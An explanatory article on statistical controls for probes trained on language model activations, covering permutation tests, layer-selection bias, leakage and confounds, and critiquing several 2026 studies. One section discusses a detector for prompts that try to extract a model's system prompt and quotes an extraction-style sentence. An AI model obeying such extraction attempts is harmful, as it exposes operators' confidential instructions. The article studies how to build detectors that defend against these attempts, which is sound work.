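# Shuffled-label, last-prompt-token and prompt-only controls for probe results

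## What a probe score shows and what else could produce it

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to predict some property of the text or of the model's behaviour. Training the probe does not change the language model. Researchers have fitted probes to detect parts of speech, false statements, hidden backdoors and, in much recent work, whether the answer a model is about to give will be right. Accurate predictions are evidence that the activations carry information about the property, but they can also result from a faulty evaluation or from a cue in the prompt that correlates with the property. To test for these alternatives, researchers commonly refit the probe after shuffling the labels at random, fit it at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, or fit a classifier on the prompt alone,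 without activations. What each control can rule out depends on how researchers build and score the probe.

### Building a probe

A language model passes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In most of the work discussed here, this vector comes from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads and adds to.

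Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, followed the usual procedure. The question was whether the activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, indicate in advance if the code it writes will work. Di Cicco ran the model on 444 programming tasks, recorded the activation at the final token of each prompt (a vector of 2,560 numbers per layer), and labelled each task by whether the model's first attempt passed the unit tests. A logistic regression then learned to predict the label from the vector:

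p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the activation, w is a vector of weights, one for each entry of h, b is a constant, and p is the predicted probability that the label is positive. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds them up, so the probe measures how far the activation lies along one direction. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimize the total error on the training examples, where the error is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one. Most researchers add a penalty on large weights.

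A close fit to the training examples does not show that a probe has found a signal. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, fitted a probe with 8,192 inputs to 100 examples and pointed out that such a probe will fit its training data perfectly whether or not any signal exists. *Intention Collapse* (2026) reports an example from grade-school mathematics problems, where a probe on a Mistral model scored 1.00 on its training data but 0.57 on new data, with 0.5 being chance. Only the held-out score counts, which is the score on examples not used to fit or choose the probe. When data are scarce, researchers get this score by cross-validation. They divide the examples into, say, five folds, fit the probe on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until every fold has been scored.

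### Accuracy, AUROC and chance

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the label, and chance accuracy depends on the balance of the classes. In Jalal-Kamali's data, 42 of the 100 responses asked for clarification and 58 did something else, so a classifier that ignored the activations and always guessed "something else" would be right 58% of the time. Jalal-Kamali therefore reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, on which a constant guess scores 0.5.

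Most studies of correctness probes use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It needs no threshold, because it only asks about order. Write s⁺ for the probe's score on a random positive example and s⁻ for its score on a random negative one:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

*Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) defines AUROC as the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counted as half, and notes that this definition doesn't work when the test set holds only one class. The rule for ties determines the result for any classifier that gives many examples the same score. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a random ordering has an expected AUROC of 0.5 at any class balance. A worthless probe can still score some way from 0.5 on a small test set, which is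 one reason to compare a probe's score with many shuffled-label reruns and not with 0.5 alone.

AUROC can also make a probe look better than it is when positives are rare. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, describes a simulation in which a classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.95 but an average precision of only 0.32. Average precision depends on how many of the flagged examples are actually positive. A probe for rare failures could therefore have a high AUROC and still raise mostly false alarms.

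### Why the token position matters

Attention lets the activation at one token depend on other tokens. In standard models that write text from left to right, it can draw only on earlier tokens, so the activation at the last prompt token depends only on the prompt. Activations at the tokens the model then generates also depend on the text written so far, including the random choices made in sampling it.

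When several responses are sampled from one prompt, they share a single activation at the last prompt token because they have not yet diverged, so a probe there gives them all the same score. By the end of the reasoning each response has its own activation, which a probe can use to separate a good response from a bad one.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher has 200 questions with checkable answers and uses each as a prompt for a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The researcher samples ten responses to each prompt, 2,000 in total, and labels a response positive if its final answer is wrong. For each response, the researcher records the activation at the end of the reasoning, just before the final answer. The researcher then fits a logistic regression on the responses to 160 of the prompts and tests it on the responses to the other 40. This end-of-reasoning probe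 has an AUROC of 0.85.

Suppose also that 120 of the 400 test responses are wrong. Always predicting "right" would then give an accuracy of 70%. The AUROC compares each of the 120 wrong responses with each of the 280 right ones, which makes 33,600 pairs, and the probe puts 85% of them in the correct order. At most 840 of these pairs (2.5%) compare two responses to the same prompt, and that maximum requires every prompt to have exactly three wrong responses and seven right ones. The AUROC of 0.85 therefore depends almost entirely on how the probe ranks responses to different prompts.

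The researcher used a group split, keeping all ten responses to a prompt on the same side. If the 2,000 responses had been split at random in the same proportions, a typical test response would have had about seven of the nine other responses to its prompt in the training set. A probe that only recognised the prompt could then have predicted the test response's label from the labels of those other responses.

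### What else could produce the 0.85

Leakage can produce a good probe score even if the model's activations don't encode an impending error. It occurs when information from the test examples or their labels reaches the fitting or selection of the probe. This can easily happen when a researcher chooses which of a model's dozens of layers to probe. Fitting a probe at each layer and reporting the best test score uses the test set to make that choice. Di Cicco avoided this with nested cross-validation, choosing the layer inside each training portion and scoring the chosen probe once on untouched data. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a simpler remedy, which is to choose the layer on a separate development set. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports the maximum over layers and states that it has no further holdout. Cross-validation alone doesn't prevent leakage because, as *Which Leakage Types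 Matter?* (2026) observes, reporting the best of several cross-validated averages is already selection on the validation folds.

The choice of layer matters much more in some studies than in others. Di Cicco's eight candidate layers had cross-validated AUROCs between 0.873 and 0.878, so choosing a different one could not have changed the result much. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, tested a probe for conflicts between a model's memory and the text in its context. On one comparison, the probe scored 0.53 at layer 22 and 0.98 at layer 28, a difference so large that the choice of layer can decide the conclusion.

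Leakage also occurs when related examples fall on both sides of the train/test split, and this is probably the easiest form to introduce by accident. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, admits that it inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model, because each source item had produced several rows and a random split had spread them across the training and test sets. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports inflation of up to 0.03 AUROC when questions about the same financial document fall into different folds. The effect was much larger in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), where a control built to be uninformative reached AUROCs near 1.0 because identical or nearly identical activations were in both the training and test folds. Grouping the duplicates removed this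 source of leakage.

A probe score can also be too low. Yen's training data came in pairs, two versions of one example with opposite labels. Under a random split, many test rows had a near-copy in the training set with the opposite label, and held-out accuracy at one layer fell to 0.244, well below chance. Splitting by example, which kept both versions together, gave 0.56.

A confound is a property, other than the one claimed, that varies with the label and that the probe could detect instead. Unlike leakage, which makes the score itself wrong, a confound leaves the score correct but the claim wrong. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives a simple example in which a probe that seems to find grammatical category may only be detecting which word is present. Splitting the data by prompt doesn't remove this kind of confound, because the cue also varies with the label in new prompts.

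In the invented example, the obvious confound is the difficulty of the question. Suppose that half of the test prompts are hard and the model answers five in ten of them wrong, while the other half are easy and it answers one in ten wrong. A probe that detected only whether the prompt was hard would give the higher score to 100 of the 120 wrong responses and 100 of the 280 right ones. Its AUROC would be 0.74, with no information about the particular response. Even a cue as crude as the number of tokens in the prompt predicted success in Di Cicco's data with an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.881 for the probe. *Confidently Wrong* fits a probe to an untrained, randomly initialised copy of a model, and the probe still reached 0.625 from surface features of the text.

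The written reasoning may also contain a cue, because a model often states its conclusion before it reaches the answer line. Kirin found that 871 of 1,557 answers to a set of logic questions had already given the correct conclusion before the point where the probe stopped reading. A probe in that position may be checking a stated answer rather than predicting one. Reading earlier does not fully solve this problem. When Kirin cut the reasoning at 48 tokens and kept only the responses that had not yet stated an answer, the probe scored 0.758, but a text classifier fine-tuned on the same visible tokens scored 0.770.

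The probe may also have memorised its training data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used tasks with random labels to test whether high accuracy means that a representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has simply learned the task. A large probe can memorise easily. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a probe with 107,520 inputs that fitted randomly permuted training labels perfectly and then scored 0.492 on real test labels. As that test score suggests, memorisation does little for the held-out score unless the training and test sets have something in common. In Hewitt and Liang's work they shared words, and in the invented example they would have shared prompts if the researcher had split the responses at random.

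Each of the three controls tests only some of these alternative explanations. Refitting the probe on shuffled labels gives the score that the procedure produces when the labels carry no information, which tests for memorisation and leakage through selection. A probe at the last prompt token measures how well the activations predict the label before the model writes any reasoning, which tests for a cue in the prompt. A classifier that receives only the prompt's text tests whether the wording or length is enough to predict the label without the model's activations. Related examples require a group split before any of these controls are run. None of the three controls detects a cue in the written reasoning, so a researcher who suspects one also has to give a text classifier the reasoning, as Kirin did.

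### Decodable and used

Even when every other explanation for a score has been ruled out, the score shows only that the information is decodable, meaning that a classifier can extract it from the activations. The model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. None of the three controls tests whether the model uses the information, because none of them changes anything inside the model.

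To test whether a model uses the information a probe reads, a researcher has to intervene on the model. Jalal-Kamali did this with the Llama model whose requests for clarification a probe could predict. Adding the relevant direction to the activations raised the rate of such requests from 40% to 86% of test items. Removing it cut the number of requests from 21 in 50 to 9 in 50, while removing a random direction cut it only to 19. Kirin's probe predicted which answers would be right, but steering the model along probe-derived directions did not improve them. The model may still use the information, since a different method or stronger steering might have worked. Kirin claims only that the probe can read it.

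Whether the gap matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A monitor that flags likely errors needs only decodable information, and Barez and colleagues defend probes for detection on this ground. A researcher who claims that the model uses an internal signal of its own error needs the intervention.

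## Refitting the probe on shuffled labels

A probe's score on the real labels is not evidence of a signal if the same procedure scores about as well on shuffled labels. This comparison is a permutation test, and Ojala and Garriga set out its null hypotheses and test statistics for classifiers in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (2010). Several recent probing papers use a version of this test, and some draw conclusions that do not follow from it.

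### The procedure and its p-value

The researcher runs the complete analysis on the real labels, records the score T, and then does the following:

1. Randomly reassign the labels among the examples and leave the activations where they are. The numbers of positives and negatives stay the same.
2. Rerun every step that used the labels, such as drawing balanced folds, selecting features, choosing the layer and the regularisation strength, and fitting the probe.
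3. Compute the score by the same rule as in the real run.
4. Repeat the first three steps m times, and count the number of shuffled runs, b, that score T or higher.

The p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If the labels have nothing to do with the activations, the real labelling is one more random assignment. The real score and the m shuffled scores are then m + 1 numbers in random order, and the chance that the real one ranks in the top b + 1 is (b + 1)/(m + 1), or less if there are ties. Without the 1 added to both b and m, a real score that beat every shuffled run would have a p-value of zero, which no finite number of random shuffles can justify. Phipson and Smyth made this point in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (2010).

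The number of shuffles therefore determines the smallest possible p. With 20 shuffles, p cannot go below 1/21, or 0.048, and a single shuffled run that matches the real score raises it to 0.095. With 100 shuffles, the minimum is 1/101, or 0.0099. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, applied the test to health data from wrist sensors and smartphones and treats 999 shuffles as the standard for a headline result, though Alve's own runs used fewer. For a classifier that identified people with depression from their movements, none of 201 shuffled runs reached the real AUROC of 0.928, so p was 1/202, or 0.005. For a classifier that used smartphone data, 9 of 57 shuffled runs did at least as well as the real AUROC of 0.636, so p was 10/58, or 0.17.

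The null hypothesis is that the activations and the labels are independent. Strictly, the test needs the labels to be exchangeable, which means that, given the activations, every reassignment of the labels to the examples is equally likely. Independence between activations and labels guarantees this when the examples are independent of one another, but not when several responses share a prompt. The shuffle then has to take this grouping into account.

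A small p-value is evidence that the features and labels are dependent, but it doesn't identify the source of the dependence, which could be the claimed property, the length of the prompt or a copy of the label hidden among the features. Nor does a large p-value establish independence. Only 7 of the 38 people in Alve's smartphone data were positive, so the test could easily miss a real but moderate signal.

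### What the researcher has to rerun

The fastest version of the test keeps the probe's held-out predictions and shuffles the labels against them, without refitting the probe. This is a valid test of one fitted probe if the test examples are independent and played no part in fitting or choosing it. After cross-validation, it rejects the null hypothesis a little too often, because every prediction comes from a probe fitted to the labels in the other folds. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, a software package for finding leakage in biomedical models, measured the error on simulated data with no signal. At a nominal 5% level, the test rejected 7.8% of the time, and the rate rose from 6.0% with 10 features to 10.5% with 100. Activations have thousands of features, more than the simulations covered. By default, the package refits the model for each shuffle.

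*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) provides similar evidence from residual-stream probes. It tests for benchmark contamination, where test questions have leaked into a language model's training data, by fitting a probe to distinguish the suspect questions from comparable ones the model has not seen. Braun simulated activations with no contamination and compared two ways of testing the result at the 5% level. Resampling the questions while holding the fitted probe fixed produced false alarms in 3.0% to 8.7% of cases, depending on the settings. A permutation test, which shuffled the labels and refitted the probe each time, produced them in 2.0% to 2.5%. The two methods differ in more than refitting, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, but it does show that the uncertainty from fitting the probe is large enough to matter.

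Refitting is also cheaper than it sounds. The language model runs only once, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the activations. Thirty-two layers and five folds require 160 small fits per run, or 16,160 for the real run and 100 shuffles. Braun reduces the cost further by using ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. Its held-out predictions are a fixed matrix times the vector of labels:

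û = Πy

The matrix Π depends only on the activations, the folds and the penalty, so the researcher computes it once per layer and multiplies it by each shuffled y. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles for a 24-layer model take seconds on a laptop. This shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression because its predictions are not linear in the labels.

In the evidence so far, selecting a pipeline matters more than fitting it. Alve simulated groups of 40 people with no real effect and picked the best of eight candidate pipelines. Shuffling the labels for the winning pipeline alone gave a false-positive rate of 24% at the 5% level, while repeating the whole search within each shuffle gave 4%. The simulations are small, with six false positives against one in 25 datasets, but the mechanism is clear. The best of eight pipelines tends to score above chance even on random labels, and a null distribution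 built without the search doesn't account for this. Including the search raised the 95th percentile of the null from 0.667 to 0.719.

On the real wrist-sensor data, repeating the selection raised the mean of the null by 0.044 (95% interval 0.022 to 0.068). Alve calls this result exploratory because it uses 23 shuffles. The conclusion was the same with or without repeating the selection, because the real score was far above both nulls and each version gave p = 1/24, the lowest value possible with 23 shuffles. Repeating the selection would matter for a probe with an AUROC of 0.68.

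Some steps use the labels in ways that are easy to miss. Alve's folds were stratified, so each contained about the same share of positives. An early version of the analysis drew the folds from the real labels and kept them for every shuffle, which left them unbalanced for the shuffled labels. The mean of the null was 0.471, and a null that is too low makes the real score look better than it is. Redrawing the folds for each shuffle brought the mean close to 0.5.

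The method in Braun's paper subtracts a baseline, estimated by splitting the unseen questions into two halves, and the shuffles held that baseline fixed. When Braun re-estimated it with different random splits on four audits of deliberately contaminated models, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution. Including this extra variation raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. In probe experiments too, anything estimated from the data and used in the score, including a baseline or a threshold, adds uncertainty that shuffling the labels may not capture.

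The test cannot account for choices the researcher made before settling on the analysis. If three prompt templates gave poor scores and a fourth gave a good one, shuffling the labels under the fourth template doesn't repeat that search. Alve recommends fixing the analysis in advance or confirming the result on new data.

### How high the best of 32 layers can score by luck

Choosing a layer is the most common form of selection in probing, and its effect is easy to estimate. Suppose that the probe at each layer ranks the test examples at random. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the AUROC at one layer has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

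√[(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋)]

For 100 positives and 100 negatives, the standard deviation of the AUROC under chance is 0.041. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 32 layers would score about 0.585 on average with no signal, and would exceed 0.62 one time in twenty.

| Test examples, half of them positive | Standard deviation at one layer | Average best of 32 layers | Level exceeded one time in twenty |
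|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.058 | 0.620 | 0.671 |
| 200 | 0.041 | 0.585 | 0.621 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.538 | 0.554 |

These figures are probably too high for a real model because they assume that the layers are independent. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a lucky ranking at layer 20 is likely to be lucky at layer 21 too. If all 32 layers gave the same ranking, choosing the best would add nothing. A real model falls somewhere between these two cases, but the researcher doesn't have to work out where, because a shuffled run that also takes its best layer has the same correlations between layers as the real run and so includes the right amount of luck.

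If the real score comes from the best layer, the researcher should compare it with the score from each shuffled run's own best layer. Using the average shuffled score over all layers would compare a maximum with a mean. Choosing the layer using only the training data, as Di Cicco did, avoids this problem in both the real and the shuffled runs.

### Why a probe that memorises still scores 0.5

Probes usually have more dimensions than training examples. With 80 examples and activations of 4,096 numbers, fitting a linear probe exactly means solving 80 equations, one for each example:

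w·hᵢ = yᵢ

If no example's activation vector is a linear combination of the others, the probe's 4,096 weights can fit any set of labels exactly, so the probe fits shuffled labels as well as real ones.

On a new example with activation h, the smallest such solution gives a score of the form

w·h = Σᵢ aᵢ (hᵢ·h)

Each training example contributes to a new example's score according to how similar their activations are, with a coefficient aᵢ that depends on the training labels. Shuffling makes those labels random, and so the coefficients are random too and contain no systematic information about which new examples are positive. The probe has memorised 80 labels that don't help it classify clean held-out data.

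When the training classes are balanced, the average AUROC at a fixed layer against the real test labels is exactly 0.5 over all shuffles of the training labels. Each shuffled labelling is as likely as the one with its positives and negatives swapped. Logistic regression fitted to the swapped labels has the same weights with the opposite sign. This reverses the ranking of the test examples, so an AUROC of 0.56 becomes 0.44, and the two average 0.5.

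This argument holds for a probe of any size and for any test set, even one in which every example has an identical copy in the training set. A mean of 0.5 after shuffling the training labels is therefore not evidence that the probe is too small to memorise or that the split is clean. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* reports a near-chance score from a probe that had memorised permuted labels, which is the expected result. To measure capacity, the random labels have to recur in the test set, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, where every occurrence of a word has the same random label.

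The same reasoning applies to more than two classes. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, trained probes to classify the documents supplied with a question as sufficient to answer it, insufficient or contradictory. Each question appeared once in each class, so the three classes were balanced and chance accuracy was 0.333. With randomised labels, the average accuracy was 0.332.

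Shuffling all the labels is a better default than shuffling only the training labels, which can reduce the test's power to detect a real signal. If a one-dimensional activation predicts the label perfectly, the real probe has an AUROC of 1. A probe fitted to shuffled training labels gets a positive or negative weight by chance, so it scores 1 or 0 on the real test labels. About half of the shuffled runs therefore match the real one, and the p-value is about 0.5 even though the signal is perfect. Shuffling the test labels too avoids this because they no longer depend on the activation, so the scores cluster around 0.5. The problem should be milder with thousands of dimensions, but it can still widen the null distribution when the label aligns with a direction in which the activations vary a lot.

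### A leak the shuffle detects and a cue it misses

Selecting features before cross-validation is an old mistake in genomics. Korkmaz notes that choosing genes on the full dataset can greatly inflate the performance of even a simple classifier. Selecting activation dimensions this way can cause the same problem. Suppose a researcher has 100 examples, half of them positive, with 4,096-dimensional activations that are pure noise. Before dividing the data into folds, the researcher uses all 100 labels to pick the 20 dimensions whose averages differ most between the classes.

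In a noise dimension, the difference between the class averages has a standard deviation of 0.2, in units of that dimension's own spread. The 20 largest of 4,096 such differences average about 3.1 times that, or 0.62. The researcher computed the differences on all the examples, so they are present in the test folds as well as the training folds. A probe that adds up the 20 dimensions, each with the right sign, separates the class averages by 20 × 0.62 = 12.4. The spread within each class is √20, or about 4.5. The probe therefore reaches an AUROC of roughly 0.97, even though the activations contain no signal.

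If each shuffled run repeats the selection with its own labels, it also finds 20 dimensions that fit those labels by chance and scores roughly 0.97. The real score then doesn't stand out, its p-value could fall anywhere from 1/101 to 1, and the researcher can see that the procedure produces high scores even when the labels are random. If the researcher instead selects the dimensions once, with the real labels, and then shuffles, the 20 dimensions have no relation to the new labels. The shuffled scores scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the same spurious score gets p = 1/101. Selecting the dimensions within each training fold would have brought the real score back to about 0.5.

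The shuffle therefore detects this kind of leakage only if the researcher repeats the leaking step after shuffling. Korkmaz simulated what happens otherwise by adding a feature derived from the outcome to datasets where the outcome had no real relation to the original predictors. The permutation test rejected the null every time when the added feature was a noisy copy of the outcome, and 92% to 99% of the time when it was the average outcome for each subject or laboratory batch. A researcher who took rejection as a sign of a valid result would have accepted nearly all of these leaks.

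In these simulations, Korkmaz kept the predictions fixed and shuffled the labels, but refitting would not have exposed the leaks. The extra feature came from the real labels and would have kept its values through every shuffle, so it would have predicted the real labels but not the shuffled ones. Korkmaz says the test cannot distinguish leakage from a genuine signal in this situation.

Shuffling the labels also fails to expose a cue in the prompt, for the same reason. In the invented example, a probe that detected only whether the prompt was hard had an AUROC of 0.74. Shuffling breaks the link between difficulty and error along with every other link to the labels, so the shuffled scores would fall around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. With 100 shuffles, the p-value would almost certainly be 1/101, the same as for a probe that detected a sign of error in each response. If every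 positive prompt ended in a question mark and every negative one in a full stop, the probe could reach an AUROC of 1.0 from punctuation alone and still pass the test.

This problem arises in research on contamination. Braun points to datasets in which the texts a model was trained on are older than the texts it wasn't, so a classifier with no access to the model can tell them apart by topic and style. On such datasets, a permutation test on a probe would reject independence even if the model had memorised nothing. Braun therefore requires the two sets of questions to be comparable before running the test.

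### Do the published conclusions follow?

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) probed four models for whether a proposed answer to a medical question was correct. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. They trained the probe on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested it on the other 100, which gave 200 test examples per style.

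The probe's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.77 with real labels. After the researchers shuffled the training labels and refitted the probe, its AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers. They conclude that the probe detects correctness and not spurious structure in the activations.

The 0.488 is weak support for this. Every question contributed one correct and one wrong answer, so the training classes were balanced, and by the mirror-image argument the expected score is 0.5 whatever information the probe uses. The real scores also come from the best layer, chosen on the test examples. The matching best-layer scores with shuffled labels are higher than 0.488. They averaged 0.54 to 0.58, depending on the question style, and reached 0.622 for one model on the patient-style questions.

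Chance explains shuffled-label scores of this size. The researchers probed every second layer, which makes 16 probes for a 32-layer model such as Llama-3-8B, and the best of 16 independent layers would average 0.57 on 200 examples. A maximum of 0.62 across 16 combinations of model and style is therefore unsurprising. In one combination the best layer scored only 0.497, which suggests that scores at different layers are correlated. The scores with real labels, 0.71 to 0.77, are above all of the shuffled ones, so chance and the choice of layer are poor explanations for them.

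Spurious structure could still explain the result, and the study's other experiments give some reason to suspect it. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions, the same probe had an AUROC of only 0.561. Rephrasing 100 of these questions in the MedQA style while keeping the answers word for word left it at 0.559. When Claude rewrote the answers as well, it rose to 0.727. The medical content was supposed to stay the same, so the probe may rely partly on how Claude words correct and incorrect answers. Mishra and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't isolate one factor, because the fully rewritten items share both their style and their rewriting conventions with the training data. Their overall conclusion, that the signal is partly tied to the structure of the dataset, is more cautious and better supported than what they infer from the shuffle.

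Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, make a broader claim for the control. They wanted to detect prompts that try to make a model reveal hidden instructions or documents. Their method appends a sentence such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" to the input and records the log-probability the model assigns to each token of that sentence. A small neural network then classifies the input from these log-probabilities rather than from the model's activations, but the logic of the control is the same. Across eleven models, two versions of the method, two kinds of attack and four test sets, the shuffled-label scores ranged from 0.500 to 0.531. The researchers conclude that their classifiers did not memorise specific samples and that the evaluation was free of contamination.

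Each of their shuffled scores is the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so it cannot fall below 0.5. Chance performance therefore averages slightly above 0.5, at about 0.508 for independent examples in one of their test sets, which has 1,600 attacks and 1,472 harmless prompts. This is a minor point, but it means that readers can't check whether the shuffled-label AUROCs themselves were centred on 0.5.

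The claim about memorisation is harder to defend. The attacks came from 83 templates. About 58 of them appeared in training, each in roughly a hundred examples, all labelled as attacks. A classifier that memorised the effects of those templates would do well on new examples of them. Shuffling the labels one example at a time gives each template a mixture of labels, which leaves nothing consistent to memorise, so the shuffled classifier scores near 0.5 whether or not the real one relied on memory. The test set in which both the attacks and the hidden content were new provides much better evidence. On that set, the version that describes the act of leaking, as in the sentence quoted above, kept an AUROC of at least 0.94 on every model.

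An ablation by Zhang and colleagues shows that shuffling the labels does little to detect reliance on surface cues. They removed the added sentence and classified each input from the log-probabilities of its last 20 tokens. This variant scored between 0.91 and 0.998 on familiar attacks. With new attacks and new content, its lowest score was 0.545, down from 0.983 on the same model. The researchers attribute the drop to a reliance on surface patterns in the input. Shuffling the labels would have lowered this variant's score to about 0.5, just like that of the version that generalised.

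## Shuffles that keep part of the data's structure

A plain shuffle removes every regularity that links the labels to the activations, so it can't show which ones a probe relied on. Other shuffles keep one regularity and remove the rest. If a probe refitted after such a shuffle still scores above chance, the remaining regularity is enough to produce that score.

### One random label per word

Hewitt and Liang designed their control tasks for probes of grammar. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes a vector for each word in a sentence, and the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. To build the control task, they did the following:

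1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word, using the tag frequencies of the real data so that the classes have about the same balance.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence around it.
4. Train the same kind of probe on these tags and score it on held-out sentences.

If "run" draws the tag for adjectives, it is an adjective in every sentence. No rule of grammar predicts this, so a probe can get the tag right only by recognising "run" from its vector and recalling the tag from training. It can do that for any word that also appears in the training sentences. The highest accuracy it can expect is therefore

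ceiling = q + (1 − q)·c

Here q is the share of test tokens whose word also occurs in training, and c is the accuracy of guessing on the remaining tokens. For example, with q = 0.95 and c = 0.12, the ceiling is about 96%.

Hewitt and Liang compare the two tasks by subtraction:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
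|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large network are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the network also predicts 92.8% of the arbitrary tags correctly, so it could have achieved most of its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones by memorising which tag each word usually has. This doesn't prove that it did, because the control measures how much a probe can memorise, and the real task may not require memorisation. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, lowered the large network's selectivity slightly, from 4.5 to 4.1.

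A plain shuffle would not have shown the difference between these probes, because each occurrence of "run" would get its own random tag and both probes would score about as well as a constant guess.

### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need baselines but object to the control task. They argue first that giving each word a fixed tag removes ambiguity. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. This and the random choice of tags make the task look little like language.

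The objection is a good reason not to read selectivity as an amount of grammatical knowledge. The two tasks differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned, and selectivity can even be negative, which an amount of knowledge cannot be. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on ELMo's vectors to find the word on which each word in a sentence depends. In the control version, each word had a fixed, randomly chosen rule to pick itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A network with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7.

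Pimentel and colleagues also point out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the control task as well as anything can. It returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. But the lookup table receives the word itself, while a probe receives a vector and has to recover the word from it. The linear probe's 71.2% suggests that this is far from trivial for a linear classifier.

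Their deeper disagreement is about the purpose of probing. They define it as estimating the mutual information between the representation R and the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A probe's expected cross-entropy in predicting T is never below H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the information R carries about T, and the probe with the lowest expected cross-entropy gives the tightest bound. On this view, researchers should use the best probe available, however large, and have no reason to penalise memorisation, because it is part of knowing a language.

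This argument is sound for mutual information, but most probing studies are meant to answer a different question. Pimentel and colleagues show that under mild assumptions a model's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence, because the sentence could in principle be reconstructed from them. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a model that has computed the parts of speech from one that has only stored the words. They acknowledge this and suggest studying how easily a probe can extract the information, but they don't define ease of extraction. Limiting the probe's capacity is a crude way to measure that ease, and control tasks help to set the limit.

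They propose a different baseline, called a control function, which changes the probe's input and leaves the labels alone. The function c reduces each vector to the identity of its word, and the gain is the information lost in doing so:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

For part-of-speech tags, multilingual BERT, a language model trained on many languages, had a higher estimate than fixed word vectors in only five of eleven languages. In English the gain was 4.4% of the uncertainty about the tag. Word identity was already enough for most of the task, which fits Hewitt and Liang's worry about memorised words. The equivalent control for correctness probes is a classifier that is given only the text of the prompt.

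Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found an unexpected problem with selectivity. Their probe puts a trainable prefix, 200 artificial tokens long for this task, before the text and takes the predicted tag from the language model's own next-token probabilities, so it needs no separate classifier. They compared it with a linear probe and a neural network probe on GPT-2, then repeated the comparison on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

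| Probe | Real tags, trained model (%) | Control tags, trained model (%) | Selectivity | Real tags, random model (%) | Control tags, random model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the random model, the prompting probe barely beat a constant guess on the real tags (12.58%), which suggests that it learns little by itself. But it had the worst selectivity of the three probes on the trained model. The two tests are supposed to measure the same thing, and Li and colleagues traced the disagreement to the faulty assumption that only the probe can contribute to the control score. All three probes did much worse on the control tags when the model's weights were random, so the control score also depends on the activations.

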